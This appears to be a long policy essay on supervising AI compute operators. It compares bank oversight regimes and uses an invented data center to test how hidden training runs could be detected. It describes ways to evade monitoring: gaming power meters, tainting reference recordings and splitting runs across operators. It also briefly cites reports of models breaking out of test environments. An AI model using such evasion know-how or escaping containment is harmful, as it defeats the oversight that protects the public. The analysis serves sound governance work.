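The European Supervisory Authorities chose the 19 companies between April and November 2025, drafted plans for 2026 and set up the examination teams by the end of the year, according to their *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). They made the banking authority the lead overseer of all 19. DORA gives that job to whichever authority covers the largest share of the assets held by a provider's customers, and banks have very large balance sheets.

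The authorities do not appear to have published any examination findings as of early December 2026. This is little evidence of how hard the teams are working, because recommendations are private unless a company refuses one without good reason.

The first incident report under DORA covers 3,383 major technology incidents that financial firms reported (ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*). Outside companies caused almost a third, and two-thirds of all the incidents did little or no harm to customers and transactions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). If later reports show fewer failures at outside companies, regulators' oversight of those companies may be helping, though firms still report incidents inconsistently.

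### Britain's nine critical third parties

According to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), the Bank of England's financial policy committee warned in 2021 that relying on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability. Parliament passed a law on the issue in 2023, and the rules took effect in January 2025. They apply only to companies the Treasury designates, and it made its first designation eighteen months later. In October 2025, before any company had been designated, a fault at Amazon's data centers in Virginia disrupted the British banks Lloyds and Halifax.

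The UK Treasury designated the local arms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties from July 13, 2026. It added five financial technology and data suppliers on November 17, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The test is whether a disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Designation takes about six months for each company, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

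The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share oversight of cloud providers. They can require providers to test themselves against disaster scenarios, assess their own compliance and report incidents in stages, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains. They can also order a review by an outside expert, as they have long done with banks.

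Unlike the European recommendations, the British rules are binding. Regulators can publicly censure a provider that breaks them, or limit the services it can provide to financial firms. The law does not appear to let them fine it.

### The three systems compared

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | No approval needed; the bank reports the contract | No approval needed; a foreign provider must have an EU subsidiary within a year of designation | No approval needed; the Treasury designates companies already in business |
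| Access | Examines work done for banks | Demands documents, investigates and inspects | Gathers information and orders outside reviews |
| Rating | 1 to 5, confidential | Private risk profile, updated yearly | No published scale |
| Sanctions | Mostly through the bank | Daily penalties for obstruction, public naming, orders to banks | Public censure, limits on serving financial firms |

None of the three works like a bank charter. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation "is not the same as authorisation". Regulators begin oversight only once a company is too important to turn away, and a compute law that waited for companies to become critical would have the same problem.

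The European system comes closest to continuous supervision, because each provider has a standing team that decides what to examine. Its formal powers also cover more of a provider's corporate group than the British system's do. European authorities can designate the parent company and oversee every subsidiary that provides the relevant services, while the British orders name subsidiaries such as Microsoft Ireland Operations. The fault that hit Lloyds started in Virginia, so British regulators will often need information from outside the company they designated.

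### Objections from the cloud companies

Cloud companies have mostly supported the new systems in public. Amazon said it backed the British authorities' aims and would comply. Google was a little more guarded, saying the framework could improve resilience "with effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement", in a statement published with the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

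The British regulators received 62 responses to their draft rules from providers, banks and others. Providers wanted to limit the cost of complying, while financial firms wanted providers to be more accountable and share more information, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The regulators describe their approach as proportionate because it covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system. On the old argument over who is responsible for security, they say that banks must still manage their suppliers and that the new oversight is additional.

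The cloud companies will probably have to pay for their own oversight. European overseers charge them fees, based on turnover, that cover the full cost. British regulators asked on November 24, 2026 how they should divide their costs, and want answers by January 19, 2027. Depending on a few large payers is less dangerous for these regulators than it was for the Office of Thrift Supervision, because Amazon can't switch to another regulator. In Britain, the Treasury also decides which companies are overseen, so the agencies that collect the fees can't add or drop a payer themselves.

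Companies on several lists also worry about answering to each regulator separately. Bloomberg, which is on both the European and British lists, said that "a coherent global approach will be key". European and British regulators have signed an agreement to share information and coordinate. The European authorities first had to satisfy themselves that British secrecy rules were as strict as their own.

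A harder objection is that banks share cloud machines and software with other customers, so a change that makes the service safer for a bank could raise costs or cause faults for a hospital. The EU lets providers submit evidence about the effects on other customers before it finalizes a recommendation. A compute operator could raise the same objection against its supervisor, and examiners would need enough technical knowledge to tell when it was true.

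The mild public response is weak evidence that the companies would accept examiners who asked about AI. Banks are valuable customers, and their regulators want reliable cloud service, as Amazon does, whereas a compute supervisor would sometimes want Amazon to turn a paying customer away.

### What the examiners don't ask

Regulators in all three systems look for outages and weak security that could hurt finance, but they do not examine what customers train on the chips. The European guide excludes problems with services for customers that are not financial firms. British oversight covers only services to the financial sector, and the American law covers only work done for banks.

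If a company under sanctions used a front company to rent 50,000 chips from a designated cloud company, a European inspector on site would have no mandate to ask who the customer was unless the job endangered a service that banks use. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has urged the Treasury to designate AI companies that become critical to finance. That would change little, because regulators would then check whether the AI developer's service was reliable enough for banks.

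The security work should still help AI developers in some cases. Banks and AI developers may depend on the same login systems and encryption keys at Microsoft, so fixing a weakness that an examiner found there would protect both. The benefit is smaller when the AI chips are in separate data centers. Amazon built a campus in Indiana largely for Anthropic, and examiners concerned with European payments have little reason to visit it.

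## A worked examination of a hypothetical AI data center

A compute examiner would have to ask who is using the chips and for what, which financial regulators do not ask. Northfield, an invented neocloud with one site and 100,000 chips, can illustrate how much of the answer examiners could check. Each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. If every chip is working, the site can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

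Suppose the law requires operators to report any training run above 10^26 operations. California uses that threshold for AI developers and the European Union uses 10^25, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). A secret run of 10^26 operations would use about a third of Northfield's computing capacity for the quarter, equivalent to about 32,000 chips running day and night. At $2 per chip-hour, that computing time would be worth about $139 million.

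### Chips, bills and electricity

The examiners start with the chips. They compare Northfield's asset list with the manufacturer's sales records, then look for 300 chips chosen at random from the list. If they find all 300, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the listed chips are missing. The sales records are more useful for finding chips that Northfield left off the list.

The chips can provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Northfield billed customers for 140 million and says the other 76 million were idle. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which converts easily into operations. Heim and colleagues consider these billing records very hard for a customer to falsify, but Northfield could falsify them because it writes them.

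The electricity meter provides a check from outside the company. Assume that a busy chip draws 1.4 kilowatts in all and an idle one draws 0.4. The secret run took place during hours that Northfield called idle:

| | Northfield's account | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Billed chip-hours | 140 million | 140 million |
| Secret training | None | 69.4 million |
| Idle chip-hours | 76 million | 6.6 million |
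| Electricity used | 226 gigawatt-hours | 296 gigawatt-hours |

The site used 31% more electricity than Northfield's account implies, which is probably more than hot weather could explain. The reported idle time is also suspicious, because it would have cost Northfield about $150 million in lost rent.

This check would catch a careless operator, but perhaps not one that had planned for it. The electricity an operation needs depends partly on the numbers the chip is multiplying and the format they are in. An operator could run its declared work unusually cheaply and spend the saved electricity on a secret job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these differences on Nvidia's A100 chips. They then calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter could not rule out. At full speed, Northfield's chips could do 7.8 × 10^26 operations in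 the quarter, so the results scale up as follows:

| What the examiners know or assume (each row adds to the last) | Hidden work they can't rule out, as a share of full capacity | At Northfield |
|---|---|---|
| The meter reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| The electricity the declared work needs, from re-running it on their own chips | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
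| Hidden work needs as much electricity as the AI calculations tested | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| The chips were never in their coldest idle state | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

(The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format.)

Only the checks in the last two rows would expose a training run of 10^26 operations. Even the check in the second row requires knowing the chips' clock speed, which nobody can yet verify independently at a working site. The first two rows overstate how much training an operator could hide, because they include hidden work that only multiplies zeros and trains nothing. Still, when Kimpson and colleagues tried a cheating schedule on a real chip, it hid work equal to 41% of capacity. At Northfield, that would be 3.2 × 10^26 operations, about three times the run the examiners are looking for.

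### Telling training from other work

A customer could also pay for every hour and falsely tell Northfield that it was running a chatbot. The chip count, bills and electricity use would all match, so the examiners would need to know what kind of work the chips were doing.

A data center's usage records could reveal a good deal about a customer's work without anyone reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and found that they often already record how busy the chips are and how much traffic passes between machines. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy, regular traffic among them and little to the internet. The operator could ask each large customer to declare its work, then compare the declaration with these records.

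*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well software can detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. The software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest kinds of disguised training, which it had not seen before.

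These readings would help Northfield catch a dishonest customer, but they would be much less useful for catching dishonesty by Northfield itself, because it controls the software that reports them. The examiners would need tamper-resistant chips or their own sensors for that.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The sensor doesn't rely on the operator's software, but the regulator would need access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site, like the supervisory teams at the largest banks.

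In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took a different approach on the same type of chip. He recorded the electrical pattern of the work the operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that rate, monitors on all 100,000 Northfield chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Examiners would have to watch a sample of chips, or act only when many monitors raised alarms at once.

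The reference recording is another weak point. If the operator secretly ran training while the examiners were recording its normal work, the monitor could treat training as normal. In one of Kimpson's tests, about 90 seconds of training in the recording used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of secret run, and nothing indicated that the monitor had failed. So an apparently objective measurement can depend on an examiner's judgment that the operator behaved honestly during the recording.

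A meter for the whole site would be simpler to install. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise in the paper escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of cases, but it increased the computing needed for training by about 93%. With that disguise, the secret run at Northfield would fill 62% of the quarter instead of 32%, making it much harder to hide in the chip-hours.

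However, these results come from simulated data centers. Other repetitive work, including some ways of running finished models, can produce the same rhythm, so an alarm would be a reason to ask questions.

A supervisor could make training impractical instead of looking for it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) examines caps on the network connections between chips, which would let a site serve customers but not train large models. Northfield could accept such a cap on part of its site in return for lighter checks there.

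### When a customer splits the run

Now suppose the customer divides the run equally among four operators the size of Northfield. Each part is 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is about 8% of one operator's computing for the quarter and well below the reporting threshold. Each operator bills the customer correctly, and its electricity use matches the bills. Northfield's examiners could do everything right and still find no problem, because all of Northfield's records are accurate.

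When a customer splits a training run into smaller jobs, someone has to add them up. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that operators identify their customers and report large jobs to a central body. It suggests examining any job above about 10^24 operations that might be training, which is a hundredth of the legal threshold in this example. The central body would add together each customer's jobs, including those at other operators, and look for data passing between the jobs.

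Their optimism depends partly on fewer than ten companies being able to host the largest runs. The method could also fail if the parts of a run hardly needed to exchange data. If the customer used four front companies, the central body would first have to discover that they had the same owner. Rahman recommends measures that rely less on operators' reports, such as registering clusters of chips, tracking chips after sale, tracing payments and encouraging whistleblowers.

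Random checks could help too. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips regularly save evidence of what they are working on, which inspectors could later read from a sample of chips. Shavit proves that spreading a run over more chips for less time each does not reduce the chance of detection. If each chip kept a complete record, examiners who drew ten of Northfield's chips would miss the original run about one time in fifty. To do as well against the split run, they would have to draw about 46 chips from all four sites, so one supervisor would need access to every site.

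### Grading Northfield

The original run took place in the hours that Northfield called idle. When the examiners ask about the electricity, the managers admit that they let a sister company train a model on spare chips for free. Because there was no bill, nobody checked the customer or reported the run.

The existing bank-agency rating for technology providers would not fit well, because it doesn't cover what customers do. A compute rating could keep the 1-to-5 scale but use six different components:

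| Component | Invented findings at Northfield | Grade | What the grade rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | All 300 sampled chips present; sales records match | 1 | Almost entirely measurement |
| Customer identification | 38 of 40 sampled files complete; no file on the sister company | 3 | A count of files, but judgment about who really owns each customer |
| Workload reporting | One run of 10^26 operations unreported | 4 | A measured run, but judgment about how serious the lapse was |
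| Security | Testers reached the billing system but couldn't copy a dummy model | 2 | A test result, but judgment about whether real thieves would be better |
| Incident response | Staff cut off a test customer in 11 minutes; one real incident reported late | 2 | Mostly measurement, under drill conditions |
| Management | The compliance chief knew about the free computing and asked no questions | 3 | Almost entirely judgment |

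A composite of 2 would be too generous, even though the grades average 2.5. In a bank, plenty of capital can partly make up for poor loans, because both are amounts of money. But an accurate list of chips doesn't make up for an unreported training run or a gap in network security. A sensible rule would limit the composite to one grade better than the worse of security and workload reporting, so Northfield could get a 3 at best.

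The data center's composite rating should be a 3 or a 4, depending on what the managers intended. If they forgot that the rules covered free computing, a 3 seems fair. If they left the run off the bills to keep it secret, the composite should be a 4, and the management rating should worsen too. The electricity records don't show intent, so the examiners would have to read emails and question people separately.

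The measured parts need judgment too, because somebody has to decide whether two incomplete files out of 40 are tolerable and whether 11 minutes is fast. If the supervisor published exact cutoffs, operators would probably aim just inside them, as banks did with 364-day credit lines. Without published cutoffs, operators would complain that the grades were subjective.

### Where the comparison with a bank fails

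Bank examiners mostly judge the bank's own choices, such as whom it lends to. Northfield might make no serious mistakes and still rent chips to a customer who builds something dangerous. The victims could be people with no connection to Northfield or its customer, so they could not protect themselves by choosing a better data center, the way a large depositor can choose a better bank.

A bank also has capital to absorb its losses, so examiners can tolerate some bad loans and tell a riskier bank to hold more capital. Northfield could buy insurance to compensate victims, but money would not undo the harm, so its examiners have to rely much more on prevention.

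Compute supervisors would also have little history to learn from. Researchers can test bank ratings against hundreds of failures, but there is no comparable record of disasters traced to poorly run data centers, so supervisors couldn't say how much more dangerous a data center rated 3 is than one rated 2. Even the reporting threshold is an informed guess about where dangerous abilities begin.

That guess also goes out of date. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued for two years, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation run with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The run would then take under 4% of Northfield's computing for the quarter and be far harder for the examiners to find.

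Timing is also a problem, because customers can switch chips from running a chatbot to training a new model within minutes. With all of Northfield's chips, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 29 days, less time than a full bank examination. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Michael Hsu suggests a level of continuous monitoring, between automated checks and full examinations, that draws on a bank's own risk reports and internal audits. Data center supervisors would have to rely mostly on this middle level, using live records. Examiners who arrived after the run could punish Northfield, but the customer might already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

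Some computing also involves no outside customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that financial regulation works through banks as intermediaries, while some AI companies use their own machines. If Meta trains a model in its own data center, it doesn't need to bill anyone, so examiners would have to rely on internal records of which jobs ran on which chips and check those records with their own sensors.

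### What is easier to examine than a loan

In other ways, examiners would have an easier job at Northfield than at a bank. The value of a loan depends on whether the borrower will repay years from now, so bank examiners have to forecast. Northfield's examiners could calculate the size of a training run as soon as it ends, if they knew which chips it used and for how long.

Seferis and Fist point out that a customer trying to disguise a training run can add fake activity but can't remove the computing that the training needs. A bank, by contrast, can make a bad loan look healthy by lending the borrower more money to keep up the payments.

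Few customers could afford a run worth $139 million in computing time, so Northfield's examiners could read the complete file on every customer that large. Bank examiners usually have to sample the loans. Egan and Heim also note that an operator can suspend a customer's access at any time. A bank can't easily recover a loan it has paid out when it learns something worrying about the borrower.

With Northfield's agreement, examiners could also test the system by renting chips through an ordinary-looking customer, training a harmless model, and seeing whether the staff and sensors detected it. Five such tests a year at each of 12 operators would produce 300 results in five years. These results would partly make up for the missing history of failures by showing how often the checks catch the kinds of hidden training that examiners thought to try, though they would not show how much harm the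 checks prevent.

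## Proposals to supervise AI companies, and the case for and against

Northfield's examiners could read any record, question any employee and decide for themselves what to pursue. Peter Wills argues that governments should give officials powers like these over AI companies. His proposal covers the companies that develop the most advanced models, not the ones that run data centers.

### Wills's argument

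In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as the power to get private information without opening a formal investigation, combined with discretion over what to do with it. Neither is much use alone. Officials who may request any document have to choose which ones to request, so broad access already involves discretion. And finding a danger early doesn't help officials prevent an accident if they can't act on what they found.

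Wills would start with a law requiring companies to accept supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Bank law sets the same condition for taking deposits. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Officials could ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and learn about models that a company was using privately. At first, officials might mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

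He thinks this would let governments build expertise before they write detailed rules, which would soon be out of date. He also calls the most serious risks speculative, but they are less so now than when he wrote. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is sponsoring one of the bills described below, points to models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

Many industries have inspectors, but few have officials who spend all their time on one firm. In the United States the clearest examples are the largest banks and nuclear power plants. Five conditions help to justify the expense:

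| Condition | Largest banks | AI developers | Compute operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms can satisfy a rule and defeat its purpose | 364-day credit lines | A developer can prepare a model for a known test | A customer can split a training run |
| Outsiders can't easily see the danger | Loan quality is opaque | Nobody can measure a model's dangers precisely | Officials can count chips, but real security and ownership are opaque |
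| Things change quickly | Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day | New abilities can appear before release | Chips can switch to new work in minutes |
| Failure hurts other people | Financial crises | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | The same harms at one remove, plus stolen models |
| There are few firms | Eight groups get the closest supervision | About five | Five own 71% of the computing power, but many others share the rest |

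The case for continuous supervision is slightly weaker for compute operators than for AI developers, because officials can count much of what matters in a data center, and written rules can cover much of what they can count.

This counts against supervising operators under Wills's own test. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), says governments should use supervision only when no other approach can achieve their goal, the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve it. He thinks supervising frontier developers meets these conditions.

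### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills and notes that none would override stricter state laws.

**The SAFE AI Act** comes closest to bank supervision. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced an outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, and would require models to meet government safety standards. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let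 it forbid fully automated AI research.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. At 2025's rate of growth, the world's stock of AI chips would increase about fivefold in that time. The draft also goes against the trend in banking, where the OCC and the FDIC spent 2026 narrowing what their examiners may demand.

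**The MONITOR Act** would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The approval is closer to a one-time licence, except that each model needs its own. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Independent verification organizations would do much of the checking. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions.

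**The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. She has revised it since July, when she and the Republican Jay Obernolte backed an earlier version. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into tiers:

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports |
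| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Same test, but above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Assessment by a verification organization that the government licenses |

A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, but could keep it if it had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the verifier a good reason to report problems in writing. But the bill contains very little about the regulator itself. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the July version establishes the official who would run the system in a single line of the definitions.

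The July version also lets that official raise the thresholds but not lower them. This looks like a mistake, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. A developer could soon match today's 10^26-operation models while staying under the threshold, and would then escape the law unless it had also trained a larger model.

The three bills differ on whether officials or private organizations should do the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that relies on private assessors, and suggests that the government could be faster and more independent than they are, since there are only about five frontier labs. It also warns against letting a developer release its model if the government's evaluators miss a deadline, because the strength of the requirement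 would then depend on how well the evaluators are staffed.

### Other proposals, and the stockbrokers' model

*Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reported on September 24 that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wanted the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before companies release new models. A Republican objection had blocked it by October 1, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Unlike the three bills above, it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

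The White House is acting without a new law. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. This claim rests on one brief report. The value of the audits will depend on how much the companies let the auditors see.

Some in the industry also support a self-regulating body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organization that most American stockbrokers have to join and pay for. It examines its members and can fine or expel them, and the SEC oversees it. It also uses software to search trading records from across the market for signs of manipulation, which is much like looking for a training run that a customer has split among several operators.

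FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms. An equivalent for compute operators would have a few large members, and Google and Microsoft would help write the rules for the neoclouds that compete with them. Such a body might be a good place to combine usage records, but it would be a poor judge of whether Google's security was good enough.

### Which proposals reach operators

Nearly all of these proposals cover companies because they develop models. Google and Meta would probably qualify, but CoreWeave, which mainly rents out chips, probably would not.

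| Proposal | Does it reach compute operators? |
|---|---|
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Apparently only if they also develop frontier models |
| Warner's bill on safety testing | Apparently not, since it concerns the release of models |
| White House deadline for auditors | Only if they are also frontier developers |
| Data-center bills from Virginia lawmakers | Yes, but not mainly because of dangerous AI |
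| Senate permitting bill | Apparently, as users of electricity |

Heckt (2026), in *Virginia's federal lawmakers lock in on regulating data centers*, reports that Warner and Representative Suhas Subramanyam have introduced legislation aimed at the data-center industry. Warner's proposals include disclosure by data centers. Virginia has an unusually large number of data centers, and locals tend to worry about power and neighborhoods rather than training runs.

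The U.S. Senate's permitting bill, the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on collecting data about "computational load entities", which presumably means data centers. If that data included each site's electricity use, a compute supervisor could compare it with what operators report about their chips.

A broader bill before the previous U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and "infrastructure-as-a-service" (rented computing), but it lapsed. None of the main federal bills now before Congress appears to give officials a standing right to examine compute operators for AI dangers.

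### Whether to supervise the landlord

Operators could fairly object that they only rent out computers. The developer chooses the training data, tests the model and decides when to release it. An operator can't see most of this without reading its customer's files, and it can't make a dangerous model safe. On this view, officials worried about OpenAI's models should supervise OpenAI, not the company that rents it computers.

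That is right about the models, because data-center examiners would be poorly equipped to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. If a government could afford only one set of supervisors, it should probably send them to the leading developers. Those companies make the most capable models, and officials already know who they are.

But a law on developers works best when developers identify themselves. Suppose a customer secretly trained a model at Northfield with more than 10^26 operations. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the customer would have to report to the government, but officials might never learn that it had to. They could discover the training run from Northfield's billing and electricity records. A foreign developer with no American office would also be easier for officials to reach through the American company that rents it chips.

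Preventing the theft of model weights is partly the operator's responsibility too. The July version treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident, and a large developer's safety framework has to cover cybersecurity. But the operator controls the building, its staff and much of the network. A supervisor who could examine only the developer would struggle to find faults on the operator's side.

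Developers' supervisors would therefore study models, while operators' supervisors would study security, customers and the use of chips. Google, Meta and SpaceX are both developers and operators, so one team could do both jobs at each. Anthropic and Amazon would have separate teams, which would need to share what they found at the sites Anthropic rents.

### A one-time licence or a standing team

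A one-time licence for operators would have advantages. An operator would know what it had to prove, and officials couldn't keep adding demands. No examiner would be there to hint that it should drop an unpopular customer. Licensing would also be far cheaper. If ten officials spent three months on each of twelve operators, at $500,000 per official per year, the total would be about $15 million. The standing supervisor described earlier would cost at least $165 million every year.

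A single review suits things that rarely change, such as a building's layout. But if an operator tripled its chips each year, then two years after the review, eight-ninths of its chips would have been added since. Its customers could change even faster. And if the government later found a serious fault, the main penalty available would be to revoke the licence, which the government would be very reluctant to do to Microsoft.

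Reviewing each large block of new chips would solve part of this problem. But a hyperscaler that opened new capacity every few months would almost always have an application under review, so officials would see it nearly as often as examiners see a large bank. Continuous supervision would then differ mainly in the powers it gave officials, who could also return to old sites and object to dangers that no rule mentioned.

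Wills's test helps decide how much of that extra power is justified. Written rules can require operators to identify customers, keep an accurate list of chips, and report large jobs and break-ins. Auditors can check most of this. They would have more trouble judging who really controls a customer, whether the security would stop a capable thief, or whether an odd electricity reading deserves investigation. Answering these questions requires someone who knows the company and can ask for evidence beyond what was originally requested.

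The best choice is probably a mixture. Every operator would have a few written duties, and officials would review each large expansion before it started running. The dozen or so biggest operators would also have standing teams of supervisors. These teams could use their own judgment about security and the accuracy of records, but they should not have discretion over which customers an operator serves, because a biased official could do the most harm there.

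The case is less certain under the last part of Wills's test, because nobody has shown that supervision prevents the theft of AI models. Congress could authorize the standing teams for five years and renew them only if operators got better at stopping testers from stealing dummy files. It could also shrink the teams if tamper-resistant chips could reliably report the computations they run, since written rules could then replace some of the teams' supervision.

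### Capture

Examiners can come to serve the company they supervise instead of the public, a problem known as regulatory capture. Some may hope for a job there, and others may spend so long with the company's engineers that they start to see things the same way. Wills thinks the danger is greatest where companies can pay much more than the government, as they can in AI. The research on state bank examiners found little sign of self-interest, but those examiners were not being offered several times their salary by a company like Google.

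Bank supervisors have several partial remedies. They can move examiners to another firm every five years or so, have outsiders review their work, and examine the same subject at several firms. They can also appoint someone to argue against the team's conclusions. American law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the agency.

Each remedy would be harder to apply with only twelve operators. If an examiner needed two years to understand Amazon's systems, only three years of a five-year posting would be fully informed. A long ban on joining any operator would deter the best recruits, because those companies would be most of their future job market. A ban covering only the operators they had examined would be more realistic. An independent second agency with its own right of entry would probably do more good, because a company would then have to win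 over two sets of officials.

Companies can also try to shape a regulator before it exists. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The backlash was possible because the draft had leaked. But if an examiner quietly overlooked a weakness at Amazon, few people outside Amazon and the regulator would ever know.

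### Security, mission drift and smaller firms

Wills also warns that supervisors' files would attract hackers. The risk is smaller for operators than for developers, because an examiner can judge a data center's security without a copy of any model's weights. But even if examiners read the most sensitive documents on site, the agency's staff would together know the weak points of every large operator. Keeping each team's findings separate would limit the damage from a single break-in or corrupt employee, but it would also make companies harder to compare.

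Another danger is that the supervisor's job keeps growing. People who wanted something done about water use, noise or electricity bills would naturally turn to officials with a right to enter every large data center. Each request might be reasonable, but together they could take up the time that examiners need for AI security. Singapore has a separate license for energy efficiency, which seems a sensible way to divide the work. Congress could list the supervisor's purposes in the law and require a public rule before the agency adds another. The list shouldn't be too narrow, because examiners who are allowed to look only for known dangers will miss new ones.

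Large firms might also welcome supervision because smaller competitors would find it harder to afford. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act address this with spending thresholds. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents these thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators. Lighter duties for small cloud providers would help in the same way.

Supervisors may also entrench large firms by being slow to let newcomers grow, because five familiar companies are easier to watch than fifty new ones. The sharp fall in new bank charters after 2010 may be an example, although low interest rates probably explain much of it. A compute supervisor should have to decide on each expansion by a deadline and give written reasons for refusing. If it missed the deadline, an appeals body should decide instead. Approving the expansion automatically would reward companies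 for submitting more paperwork than officials could read.

### What a few large firms can do to their supervisor

Because there are few large operators, the government can afford to assign a full team of supervisors to each one. But each company also has more leverage. If Amazon refuses to cooperate, the supervisor is in a dispute with a company whose computers many government agencies use. Five companies can also coordinate resistance far more easily than four thousand banks.

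The supervisor would need penalties it could realistically use, such as a growth limit, and knowledge that didn't come from the companies. In a new field, examiners would learn much of their trade from the engineers they were examining, and might be unable to check a claim that some security measure was impossible.

The agency could reduce this dependence by running its own small data center. Its staff could test operators' claims there and re-run samples of declared work to see how much electricity that work should use. Renting 1,000 H100s all year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $17.5 million. The agency should probably buy the chips instead, because it would otherwise be renting from a company it might have to examine.
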